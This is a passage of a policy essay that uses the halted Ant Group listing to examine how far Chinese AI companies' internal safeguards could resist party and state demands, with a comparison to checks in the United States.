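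Both sides can be right because they mostly study different decisions. A company may bargain successfully over where to build an office or how strictly to test its data, yet have no realistic way to refuse a demand that party leaders care about.

### Ant Group's halted listing

Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any previous listing had raised. The securities regulator had approved the listing in October.

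On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop mentality". On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders supply at least 30 per cent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The next evening the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there, citing the meeting and the change in regulation, and Ant stopped its Hong Kong listing too. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi had personally decided to halt the listing.

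There was a good financial reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent, or roughly 34 billion yuan, on its own books, so other lenders would bear most of the losses. If the 30 per cent rule applied to all those loans, Ant would need 510 billion yuan (about $76 billion), more than twice what it planned to raise. Investors who bought shares on 5 November without knowing this could have lost a great deal.

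Even if stopping Ant's listing was justified, it showed how little the company could do to oppose the decision. Ant's board had approved the listing but could not appeal to anyone independent of the people stopping it. Ant didn't sue, and its employees didn't publicly revolt as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, although in both cases employees stood to gain from a sale of shares, thousands of them at Ant.

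In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platforms. Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day. Ant agreed to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his voting power fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou had by then received approval to buy 10 per cent of Ant's consumer lending business, though Ant itself remained a private company throughout.

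Ma was a party member and one of China's richest people, and two companies he had founded served around a billion people. If he couldn't contest a decision by senior leaders, a much younger AI company probably couldn't either.

### What the safeguards could do

Suppose state security officers ask a Chinese AI company to search its chatbot's records for conversations with 500 critics of the party. The intelligence law requires the company to help, its licence depends on the regulator, and its party secretary may already have agreed. The company's directors can discuss the request, and a founder with majority control can't be outvoted, but directors who publicly refused would risk the company and possibly their own freedom.

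Staff could resign and join a competitor, since China has many AI developers, but the same officers could make the same request there. An engineer who told a foreign journalist about the request might break secrecy law, and one whose family needs permission to travel has another reason to keep quiet. Employees can't form an independent union, because all legal unions belong to a federation that the party leads. Chinese tech workers have protested, most famously in 2019, when they used a coding website to complain about 72-hour working weeks, but complaining about hours is much safer than objecting to surveillance.

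Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, and they sometimes win against local agencies. But party committees coordinate the courts with the police and prosecutors, and in 2017 the country's chief judge told other judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Research cited by Lin and Milhaupt found that Chinese courts favour politically connected companies even in ordinary commercial cases.

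Users in China must register with their real identities, usually through a phone number, and companies must keep network logs for at least six months. The country's privacy law also applies to government agencies, but it lets them search someone's data without notice if notice would interfere with their duties. The officers could therefore use the logs to help find the 500 critics, who would have no independent body to ask for a record of what the officers did.

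These controls restrain AI executives. The head of DeepSeek would find it very hard to build a private power base without regulators, investors or party officials noticing. The company has no similar check on party leaders, who control the police and the army.

### How far the comparison reaches

China's example shows that a government can disable a company's internal checks without buying the company or dismissing its directors. Many of the methods have American counterparts, such as small state holdings, pressure during reviews of new models and limits on foreign deals. But the United States has outside checks that matter for all these methods and that Ant did not have. Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the Department of War, newspapers published the refusal, and a federal judge ruled against the president's orders. Voters can also replace the president and Congress.

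Evidence from China can't show that soft control would destroy those American institutions, because Chinese courts and press weren't independent before the party began buying 1 per cent stakes in companies. A fairer test would be a country that had independent courts before it increased state direction of its companies.

The party's control of AI firms may be less secure than it appears. The Cairo Review points out that a laboratory could fall behind if it loses its best researchers or spends its time reporting to officials, so Beijing has to leave companies some freedom. The travel rules suggest that the party still depends heavily on a small number of engineers, at least until AI can do more of their work.
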